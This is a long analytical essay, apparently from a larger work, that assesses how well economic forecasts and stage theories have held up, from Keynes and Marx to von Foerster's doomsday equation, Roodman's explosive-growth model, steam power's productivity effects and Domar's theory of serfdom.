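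Keynes's forecast of a fourfold to eightfold rise in living standards over a century requires growth of about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Income per person in Britain and the United States is already about five times its 1930 level or more, so he was right. He had made the forecast conditional on no major war and no large rise in population, but the Second World War and a large rise in population followed.

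Keynes then argued that people would soon have enough but would still want something to do, so they might share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Employees of private American companies now work about 34 hours a week on average, including part-timers. That average would have to fall by more than half in a little over three years for his 2030 forecast to be right.

Productivity has grown enough to make a 15-hour week possible. Suppose a worker in 1930 worked 48 hours a week, and an hour's work now produces five times as much. Fifteen hours would then produce as much as 75 hours did in 1930, over 50% more than the old full week. A worker content with a 1930 income could work even less. People took some of the gain as shorter hours, particularly before 1950, but most of it as goods and services.

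Keynes saw part of the difficulty. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the wish to be better off than their neighbours, and accepted that this wish might have no limit. He seems to have underestimated how much of modern life would depend on it, and on goods that didn't exist in 1930. He also treated working hours as a choice, though employers usually set them, and he said little about who would receive the extra income. Many workers could not have lived comfortably on fifteen hours' pay.

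Keynes was wrong by his own measure, the working week. One could partly defend his forecast by pointing out that people now start work later in life and spend more years in retirement, and that paid hours in the United States average only about 21 a week across all adults. But that average would also have been far below a full working week in 1930, because most married women had no paid job.

Others made the same mistake much less carefully. In 1969 the futurist Jacque Fresco wrote that Americans could have a guaranteed $100,000 a year for working three hours a day, one day a week, for five years of their lives. He thought automation could probably achieve this within ten years, but that it probably wouldn't happen that fast because it needed a crash programme. Luu points out that several futurists expected computers to run the economy with perfect efficiency and leave everyone at leisure.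 None gave a convincing reason why the computers' owners would share the proceeds.

### Two warnings about jobs

Keynes used the phrase "technological unemployment" for a temporary problem on the way to leisure. In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin presented it as permanent, in a transition narrative in which information technology ends mass employment. He wrote that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States. He also repeated an estimate that by 2020 less than 2 per cent of the world's workers would have factory jobs.

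By 2019 about 157 million Americans had jobs, some 32 million more than in 1995, and unemployment was below 4 per cent. About one worker in seven worldwide was in manufacturing. Rifkin was right that American factories would need fewer people. Manufacturing jobs fell from about 17 million to under 13 million, though trade with China caused part of that fall. He was wrong that no other sector would take on the workers. He could reply that, because he wrote "potentially", the 90 million described only what machines could do, but his title and argument went much further.

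The claim that automation threatened 47 per cent of American jobs comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who were more careful than the people who quoted them. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they used descriptions of 70 occupations to judge by hand which ones computers could take over. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent.

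Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They wrote that computers might be able to do the work in "perhaps a decade or two", and said that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. Many journalists reported the figure as a forecast of unemployment. As a forecast of unemployment, it did badly in its first decade, when the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 144 million in 2013 to about 161 million in 2023.

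Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, and employers may still give those jobs to people, so employment data can't refute their claim. The data do show that technical feasibility is a poor guide to employment. The model gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of being automatable, but the United States had more of them in 2023 than in 2013. It gave retail salespeople 92 per cent, and their number fell by more than half a million, partly because customers were shopping online. A stronger criticism is that Frey and Osborne treated creative work as one of the main obstacles to automation, and computers have since learned to write and draw well. The second decade of their forecast runs until 2033, so their timing may still prove right even if they picked some of the wrong jobs.

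### What a hit rate can't settle

There is no agreed way to measure how hard a prediction was. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets on public questions, had won all 23 of his bets when Luu examined his record, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. That takes good judgment, but someone who always bets on things staying roughly the same will miss every big change. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successful predictions were also safe ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse by 2019.

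Arb's scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something that no existing trend suggested. Harder predictions should fail more often. Heinlein's did, since he got only 1 of his 17 hardest right. But Asimov got 48 per cent of his hardest predictions right and 42 per cent of the others, and Clarke got 58 and 45 per cent. Perhaps both men were unusually good at surprising predictions. The scorers may also have rated correct predictions as harder because they knew that those predictions had come true.

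The choice of forecasters also affects the results. Luu took futurists from Wikipedia's list, and many of them are probably on it because they made bold claims. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and Dixon 10. Luu's better forecasters were mostly technology insiders, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. But Luu chose them from memory, knowing that they had done well, and Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead. Arb's novelists may not be a neutral choice either, since one of Karnofsky's readers suggested that science fiction becomes a classic partly because its picture of the future holds up.

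Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so we can compute their hit rates but can't measure their calibration without guessing what phrases like "very likely" meant. A forecaster who gave each of twenty inventions a 10 per cent chance and saw two of them arrive would be perfectly calibrated, but would have the same 10 per cent hit rate as one who called all twenty certain and misled everyone who planned around them.

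Most of these lists also cover only people who expected great change for the better. Pessimists have a poor record too, at least on Luu's informal reading. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and later changed the date to the 1970s and 1980s. Sceptics who expected little to change have also made famous mistakes. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market. In 1987 the New York Times reported that the vision of Americans reading the news and paying bills on home computers had "proved illusory". That was a fair description at the time, but anyone who took it as a forecast was wrong within about fifteen years. Nobody who scored the futurists compiled a matching list for the sceptics, so we can't tell from their scores which side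 predicts better.

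## Whether economic history moves in predictable stages or waves

Stage theorists claim more than Keynes or Kurzweil did. They say that types of economy succeed one another in a fixed order. If they are right, a few wrong dates matter much less, because people could still work out what comes next.

### Marx's mills

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you "society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". He set out the theory behind this line in an 1859 preface. Every society has productive forces, meaning its tools, materials, skills and knowledge, and relations of production, which determine who owns the land and tools and who works for whom. The forces grow until the relations hold them back, and then a revolution brings in relations that suit the new forces. Marx listed Asiatic, ancient, feudal and capitalist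 production as successive epochs, and expected capitalism to be the last one divided into hostile classes.

Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord is poor history, because the hand-mill was more a threat to the lord than the source of his power. Medieval lords owned water-mills and charged peasants to use them, and peasants ground corn by hand at home partly to avoid the fee. In the fourteenth century an abbot of St Albans seized his tenants' hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones.

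The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more careful version in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that productive forces tend to grow throughout history, because people are short of what they need, clever enough to find better methods and sensible enough to keep them. He also argued that the level of these forces explains a society's relations of production. This seems to reverse cause and effect, since capitalism made technology grow faster. Cohen replied that a society has the relations it has because they help its forces grow, just as birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

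Jon Elster, another philosopher sympathetic to Marx, objected that this explains nothing without a mechanism. Natural selection gave birds hollow bones, but it isn't clear what selects economic systems. Cohen answered that even before Darwin explained how hollow bones arose, people had good reason to think they were for flying. That is fair, but naturalists could compare thousands of species, while historians have only a handful of economic systems. Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright added that the people who would gain from a new system may be too weak to overthrow those who would lose. Cohen later wrote that he didn't think the theory was false, but wasn't sure how to tell whether it was true.

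Several of Marx's own predictions were wrong. He expected revolution in the most industrial countries, but it came in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, where most people were peasants. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called the Russian one a revolution against Marx's *Capital*. Marx also expected workers to sink deeper into misery and the middle class to shrink, but real wages in Britain rose by more than half between 1850 and 1900, and the number of clerks, managers and professionals grew. He was right that large firms would displace many small ones, trade would become global and crises would recur.

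Marx was less rigid than many of his followers. In 1881 he told the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich that his account of the path out of feudalism applied only to Western Europe, and he thought Russia's village communes might be a starting point for a new society. This view is more reasonable, but if countries can skip a stage, the theory can't predict what comes next for them. Marx also wrote in the 1859 preface that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. Nobody can measure how much room capitalism has left, so its survival can't be evidence against the theory.

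### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could refute all theories of this kind at once. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), whose title mocks Marx's, he used "historicism" for the belief that social scientists should discover the laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future. The argument in his preface runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
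2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history by those methods.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of historical development that lets people predict history as astronomers predict eclipses.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Someone who had predicted the transistor in 1900, in enough detail to be useful, would have invented it. Popper concluded that no society can know in advance what it will discover later.

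Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law applies whenever certain conditions hold. For example, water freezes below a certain temperature at a given pressure. A trend is a fact about one place and period, and it lasts only as long as its causes do. His example was population growth, which he said might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

However, some results of growing knowledge do seem predictable. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time total production doubled. The cost of solar panels has followed a similar curve since the 1970s. A cost that falls by 20 per cent with each doubling is about 11 per cent of the original after ten doublings. A forecaster in 1976 could have drawn the curve without being able to list the improvements that would make solar panels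 cheaper. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) tested forecasts of this kind on more than fifty technologies and worked out how large the errors usually were for each number of years ahead.

Popper could reply that these curves are only trends, and some do stop. American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. But forecasters who know how often such trends break can still give useful probabilities, and Popper's argument rules out only something closer to certainty. His first two steps also don't fully support his third. Knowledge may strongly influence history as a whole but have little effect on, for example, the number of eighty-year-olds in 2050, all of whom are already adults. Popper himself accepted limited predictions about what will follow under stated conditions.

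His argument is much stronger against forecasts of social effects. Whether computers would weaken parliaments, for example, depended on political ideas that nobody had yet had. The argument also applies to sceptics who are sure that no new economic order will appear this century, because they too would need to know what people will discover.

### Rostow's 5 and 10 per cent

Economists could measure part of Rostow's theory, which guided Kennedy's aid to Latin America. He wrote that during a take-off, productive investment rises from about 5 per cent of national income or less to over 10 per cent within two or three decades. In his account, at least one manufacturing industry also has to grow fast, and a country's institutions have to let the growth spread. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, America's to 1843–60 and Japan's to 1878–1900.

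The figures come from simple arithmetic. Suppose a country needs $3.50 of new capital to produce an extra dollar of output a year. If it invests 5 per cent of its income, output grows by 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4 per cent a year. If the population grows at the same rate, output per person stays the same. If the country invests 10 per cent with the same population growth, output grows by about 2.9 per cent a year and output per person rises.

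In 1960 economists met in Konstanz to examine Rostow's theory of stages. Simon Kuznets, who had done as much as anyone to develop national accounts, compared Rostow's dates with the accounts of countries with usable figures. He did not find the jump in investment that Rostow described in the take-off decades. Investment's share of national income had usually risen more slowly. Kuznets also complained that Rostow's description made it hard to tell a take-off from the stages before and after it.

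Nicholas Crafts later estimated that investment in Britain was about 6 per cent of national income in 1760, 7 per cent in 1780, 8 per cent in 1801 and 12 per cent in 1831. The share doubled, as Rostow said it should, but over about seventy years. It rose by about one percentage point in the two decades that he called the take-off.

Growth does sometimes accelerate suddenly. Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik (2005) counted more than eighty cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth per person rose by at least two percentage points and stayed higher for eight years. Most were hard to predict from economic reforms or the other usual explanations, and many faded. The planners of the Alliance for Progress needed to know how to start a take-off, which they could not have learned from a list of countries that had experienced one.

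### Long waves

Nikolai Kondratiev, who ran an economic research institute in Moscow in the 1920s, thought that capitalist economies rose and fell in waves of about fifty years. He saw them in prices, interest rates, wages and trade in Britain, France and the United States. His figures began in the 1780s, so they covered about two and a half waves. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later attributed the waves to clusters of major inventions, such as railways or electricity, which each drove growth for a generation.

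Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's own institute, showed how easily waves can appear in random data. He took digits from a government lottery and added them up in overlapping runs of ten, and the sums rose and fell much like the English business cycle. Kondratiev had smoothed his figures with a nine-year average before he looked for long waves. A chart of his waves is therefore weak evidence for them, though this doesn't prove they were an accident.

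Statistical tests have given mixed results. Casper van Ewijk (1982) found long swings in prices but not in production in four industrial countries. Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel (2010) reported a cycle of 52 or 53 years in the growth of world output from 1870 to 2007, after smoothing over the years from 1914 to 1946. The series covers only about two and a half such cycles. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2003) tested Schumpeter's explanation with lists of major inventions and found that inventions clustered, but at random intervals.

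The Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez has a theory of waves that does not require them to be regular. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she described five surges, each with a symbolic beginning: Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the *Rocket* locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. In her account, financiers pour money into each new technology until there is a crash. Governments then adapt their institutions, and a "golden age" follows in which the benefits spread.

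The starting dates of Perez's surges are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. From those intervals, a forecaster could say only that the next surge should begin between 2004 and 2034, and would still have to judge whether a new technology had started one. Perez has argued that AI belongs to the surge that began in 1971. Others who accept her scheme say it began a sixth, and the scheme provides no way to decide between the two views.

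Perez's most specific expectation was that a golden age, a widely shared boom, would follow the crashes of 2000 and 2008. She treated the two together as the turning point of the computer surge, like the crash of 1929 in the age of the car. The golden age of mass production began after the Second World War, about sixteen years after the 1929 crash, but by 2024, sixteen years after 2008, the boom she described had not come. Output per hour in the United States grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only about half that between the financial crisis and the pandemic. Perez had said in advance that the golden age depended on governments choosing the right policies, so she can fairly blame the governments. But if a golden age arrives only when policy allows it, no one can use her scheme to predict when, or whether, one will come.

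### Acceleration and the year 2025

Some writers have looked for a single accelerating curve. As Fisher and Severini recount, the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling at a steady rate, and proposed a general law of acceleration. In a 1909 essay he extended the law to human thought and calculated when thought would reach its limit. He dated the mechanical age from 1600 to 1900 and supposed that the length of each new age, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. An electrical age would then last about 17 years and a final, "ethereal" age about four, ending in 1921. If the mechanical age lasted until 2000, the end would come in about 2025.

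Both dates have passed. The method could not have worked, because the square root of a duration depends on the unit used to measure it. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so counting in months would make the electrical age last five years.

Half a century later, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, based a calculation in *Doomsday* on much better evidence. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. If every person adds the same number of descendants on average, a population grows by a constant percentage each year. The three researchers assumed instead that people help one another against nature, so the growth rate rises with the number of people. If doubling the population doubles the growth rate, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely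 many doublings fit into a finite time.

The best fit to their data was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was only about 7 per cent.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
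| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 205 billion people, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion. The paper allowed an error of five and a half years in the date of doomsday. Even with doomsday in 2032 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula would give more than 30 billion people for November 2026.

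Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to population growth, which he wanted governments to limit, for example by taxing families with more than two children. The curve was a projection of what would happen if humanity "grows as it has grown", as the paper's subtitle put it. But Von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and that their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death.

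### Why such a good fit failed

The paper argued that its date could be trusted because the data covered almost two thousand years and the curve had to be extended by only 4 per cent of that. The extension is far larger when measured in doublings. On the paper's curve, the population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times in the remaining 68 years.

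They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the same doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This only shows that the equation is consistent with itself, and even that consistency depended on the population estimates. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, fitted a similar curve to later estimates for the years 400 to 1900, and it reached an infinite population in 1980. The curve gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were 3 billion, so population had probably begun to fall behind its old path before anyone published the equation. Taagepera's sources put the population in the year 1 at about 214 million, whereas the 1960 formula gives 95 million.

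The equation also matches the figures reasonably well with a doomsday in 2100 and a slightly different exponent, as the interactive version on the web page *End of the world in 2026?* shows.

The failure was hard to see at first. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the articles that followed, including one of his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, since there were about 5 billion people and the formula gave 4.7 billion. Actual population stayed above the curve until about 1994, but the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 2.5 per cent in 1987. Actual growth fell below that path in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before the total did, so the growth rate is the first thing to check in a forecast of acceleration.

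Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Fewer babies died, more women went to school and took paid work, contraceptives became cheap and effective, and families in cities needed children's labour less. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Von Foerster and colleagues knew that lower birth rates would stop the growth, but thought this would take a deliberate system of control, which they called a "peoplo-stat". China imposed harsh limits, but in Brazil the average fell from about six children to fewer than two without a national policy to reduce births, so it's unlikely that many couples there were responding to the warning.

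Demographers who used ordinary methods did better. In 1958 the United Nations estimated births and deaths separately for each region and projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000. That was within about 3 per cent of the actual figure, while the doomsday equation was 13 per cent too high. The UN's method was less elegant, but it included birth rates, which were about to change.

Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, argues that the equation described a real feedback loop that later broke. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food kept more people alive. World output accelerated along with population, on a path that would also have reached infinity early in this century. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children than they could feed, so extra output no longer produced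 extra people. Alexander thinks this is why output growth stopped accelerating too. If so, the equation described a trend in Popper's sense, and the trend's main cause stopped within a few years.

This is the most convincing account of the failure, though some details are weak. Alexander writes that population left its path in 1961, but the total stayed above the curve for another three decades. A reader objected that the recent slowdown looks much less striking if his graph of doubling times counts years back from 2100 instead of 2020. Alexander pointed to another graph, without dates on its axis, that shows the same break. A harder problem is that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. Alexander could answer that Americans also use ideas from abroad, and that a rising share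 of people became researchers.

### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady growth, with abrupt increases in speed between them. In his preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. This version's typical error was under 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which became infinite in 2004.

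Hanson then asked what would happen if another such change occurred. Each new mode had been more than a hundred times faster than the last, so the next would double the economy every one to three weeks. His possible dates for the change ranged from 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, to 2120. He was careful to say "if", but like Toffler he had very few earlier transitions to learn from.

Unlike most writers on the subject, he also tested his models on data that ended in 1900. The version he preferred predicted that world output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler version came closer, predicting 35-fold, although it fitted the whole history slightly less well. The preferred version also put the full arrival of the industrial mode, in which the economy doubles every 6.3 years, at about 2020. That is growth of almost 12 per cent a year, but the world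 economy grows by about 3 per cent.

### Roodman's refit

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the accelerating curve, using output instead of population. Roodman was working for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped to lead. He had estimates covering 12,000 years and a better statistical method, which allowed random shocks such as plagues and wars to speed up or delay growth and carried their effects forward.

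Roodman explains the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double the first three, output doubles. If they also double technology, the other inputs become twice as productive, so output quadruples to four. People can now add four units to each input instead of one, so every input rises from two to six and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next round it would rise 49-fold. The growth rate keeps increasing because one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it.

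Standard growth theory usually avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of research spending. Roodman (2020) argues in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that economists have a good theory of why growth accelerated over millennia, but no equally simple theory of why it has been so steady for two centuries. This is a serious objection to sceptics who treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy.

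In Roodman's fitted model, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that adding random shocks would make this explosion merely possible, but the chance of avoiding it came out at 1 in 10⁶⁹. He notes that this figure doesn't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. The figure therefore holds only if the model is right, and it is very weak evidence about whether the world economy will explode.

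Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date in turn and comparing the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, so the model did not predict the industrial revolution. Every figure since 1990 was low relative to its predictions. He concludes that nobody should take the model's prediction of infinite output literally, because some neglected factor always becomes important first. When he added natural resources in one simulation, the economy shot up and then collapsed as it used them up. He takes this as a sign that the long-run path is unstable and could lead to a boom or a disaster.

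The early data are another difficulty. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most estimates of growth before modern times extremely unreliable. The population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in one classic study, by the economist Michael Kremer, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits at least as well as a long acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that bad data should make people less sure of both accounts, and that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better figures. Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, concedes that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes but points out that this does not imply a calmer future. Hanson's model, which is built on episodes, predicts an even more violent change.

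Shorter records support different curves. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity has tended to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after fifty years. At 2 per cent a year it would reach 269. On their evidence, even steady percentage growth is too optimistic as a long-run forecast. Their data cover modern economies, so they don't show whether growth sped up over the previous ten thousand years. Roodman's data span twelve millennia but reveal little about the next twenty years.

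Roodman and Alexander both see AI as the most likely way to restore the broken feedback. If machines could do research, more output could again lead to more researchers, without population growth. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, found that models of ordinary steady growth typically predict an explosion once machines can replace human labour well enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can reverse this prediction. If doubling all the machines multiplies output by 2.14, the economy's growth rate is four times as high after twenty doublings. If each doubling multiplies output by 1.87 instead, the growth rate falls to about a quarter. Nobody can measure the true figure, because such an economy doesn't exist yet.

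Roodman's curve can be partly tested before 2047, because growth would have to rise long before then. Without the random shocks, reaching infinity in 2047 requires the world economy to be growing by about 9 per cent a year in 2026, and reaching it in 2063, at the late edge of his range, requires about 5 per cent. The world economy is growing by about 3 per cent a year, well below both paths, though shocks could delay the acceleration and a later burst could make up for it.

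## What the steam and serfdom analogies show

People who distrust stages and curves can still reason from a single past case. In arguments about AI, writers who expect slow or beneficial change tend to cite the steam engine, and those who fear for workers often cite serfdom. Historians have disputed or revised the familiar accounts of both.

### How much steam added, and when

In the familiar story, James Watt's better steam engine, patented in 1769, started Britain's industrial revolution. Engels gave a similar account in 1845, dating the history of the English working class from the steam engine and the cotton machines.

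In 1978 the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine, as Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. The economy was then growing by a little over 1 per cent a year, so without Watt, Britain would have reached its 1800 income about a month late.

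The effect was small because Britain had few steam engines. In 1800 they supplied about 35,000 horsepower, while water wheels supplied 120,000, and steam did not match water power until 1830. Marx associated the industrial capitalist with the steam-mill, but the early capitalists mostly ran their mills on water. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, far less than the 30 pounds of earlier engines, but water was still cheaper for many users. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds, but textile mills could not use them economically until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s.

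The economic historian Nicholas Crafts then measured steam's contribution from 1760 to 1910 in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). He used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. A machine can contribute in two ways. First, workers may have more of it, and this growth is weighted by the share of national income that goes to the machine's owners. Between 1800 and 1830 steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from engines was only 0.4 per cent of national income, so the contribution was 3.9 × 0.004, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. Second, the machine may become cheaper to run. At 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use gives about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of national income, which over forty years adds about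 0.05 percentage points a year.

The table gives his results in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. The last column comes from the version he published a year later, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), in which he raised the figures for the later periods.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (2003) | Total (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
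| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Steam raised output per worker by about 0.6 per cent in total in the thirty years before 1830 and, on the later figures, by about 8.5 per cent in the twenty years after 1850. Its contribution peaked roughly a century after Watt's patent. Even then, steam added less each year than the 0.68 percentage points that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

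These figures leave out what steam did for other inventions, which would be its most important contribution if it made the whole industrial revolution possible. Von Tunzelmann answered this objection for the early period by arguing that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. The objection is stronger after 1850, because smoother engines and cheap steamships probably helped factories grow and specialise. Including those effects would make steam's contribution larger and its timing later still. Britain in 1870 also used about nine times as much steam power as water power, and it is hard to see how rivers could have supplied the difference. The familiar story is right that steam mattered enormously, but it dates steam's impact about eighty years too early.

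### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economist Paul David found a similar delay with electricity. Power companies opened the first commercial generating stations in the early 1880s, but US factory productivity accelerated only after the First World War, as David and Wright describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through long iron shafts and belts. Owners put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine and built upwards to keep the shafts short. Many first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some coal and changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest.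 That required a new building, and an owner with a sound old factory had little reason to pull it down.

David made this comparison in *Computer and Dynamo* because economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. He thought that offices, like factories, would need time to rebuild their work around the new machine. His forecast of a delay did well. Computers and telecommunications added about 0.7 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and about 1.8 points between 1996 and 2001. But the analogy was a poor guide to what followed the delay. The surge faded after about a decade, whereas American productivity went on growing quickly for some forty years after the 1920s. Crafts doubted that there had been much of a delay, since computers had raised productivity far sooner than steam had. He wrote, "Perhaps the true paradox is that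 so much was expected of ICT" (information and communications technology).

### Engels' pause

Steam and electricity are used as lessons about speed, but the same period also offers a lesson about who gains. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Engels, who described it as it was happening.

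In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital more profitable. Capitalists saved much of their income and workers saved little, so at first there was less capital than the new methods could use, and its owners took most of the gain. By the middle of the century capitalists had saved enough to supply that capital, and wages then rose with output. On this account, the inequality contributed to the growth because profits paid for the factories.

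Crafts disputed this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), using better estimates of national output that were not available to Allen. He found that output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46, by Allen's own method, and that wages rose by 18 per cent, not 12, with Allen's own index of living costs. His larger objection concerns the meaning of "real wages". Suppose a mill worker makes cloth and buys bread, and the price of cloth halves while bread stays dear. The worker's pay may keep up with the value of the cloth and still buy no more bread. Crafts therefore measured wages both against the prices of what workers bought and against the prices of what the economy produced. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 per cent, while wages rose by 27 per cent by the first measure and 40 per cent by the second.

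The second measure is how income was divided between employers and workers. Crafts found that labour's share of national income was 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 per cent. Profits rose, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents, which Crafts called a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche".

Some workers did much worse than the average. Hand-loom weavers did well at first, because spinning machines made yarn cheap and increased the demand for weaving. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830 as factories installed power looms. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Crafts accepts all of this but claims that workers as a whole did not lose their share, because other kinds of work grew.

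Neither side can attribute the pause in wage growth to steam. Allen finds that real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, when steam was adding 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and grew rapidly after 1860, when its contribution was near its peak. Wars, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive until the 1840s. Allen thinks these were incidental, but Crafts's figures make them look more important. If they were, the episode is a weaker guide to what AI will do to wages.

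### Why scarce labour freed some peasants and enserfed others

Fears about workers' power often draw on the history of how serfdom began and ended. Evsey Domar of MIT proposed the best-known economic theory of that transition in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). He argued that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "but never all three".

Suppose, for example, a family on its own free land can grow 100 bushels of grain a year and needs 50 to live. It will not work for a landowner for less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left. The northern colonies of America had free land and free farmers, and few people there could live on rents. A government that wants a class of idle landowners can forbid the family to leave, and the landowner can then take up to 50 bushels. If instead the population grows until land is scarce, an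 extra family may add only 55 bushels to the harvest. Landowners can then hire free families for 55 bushels each and live on the rest of the harvest, without force.

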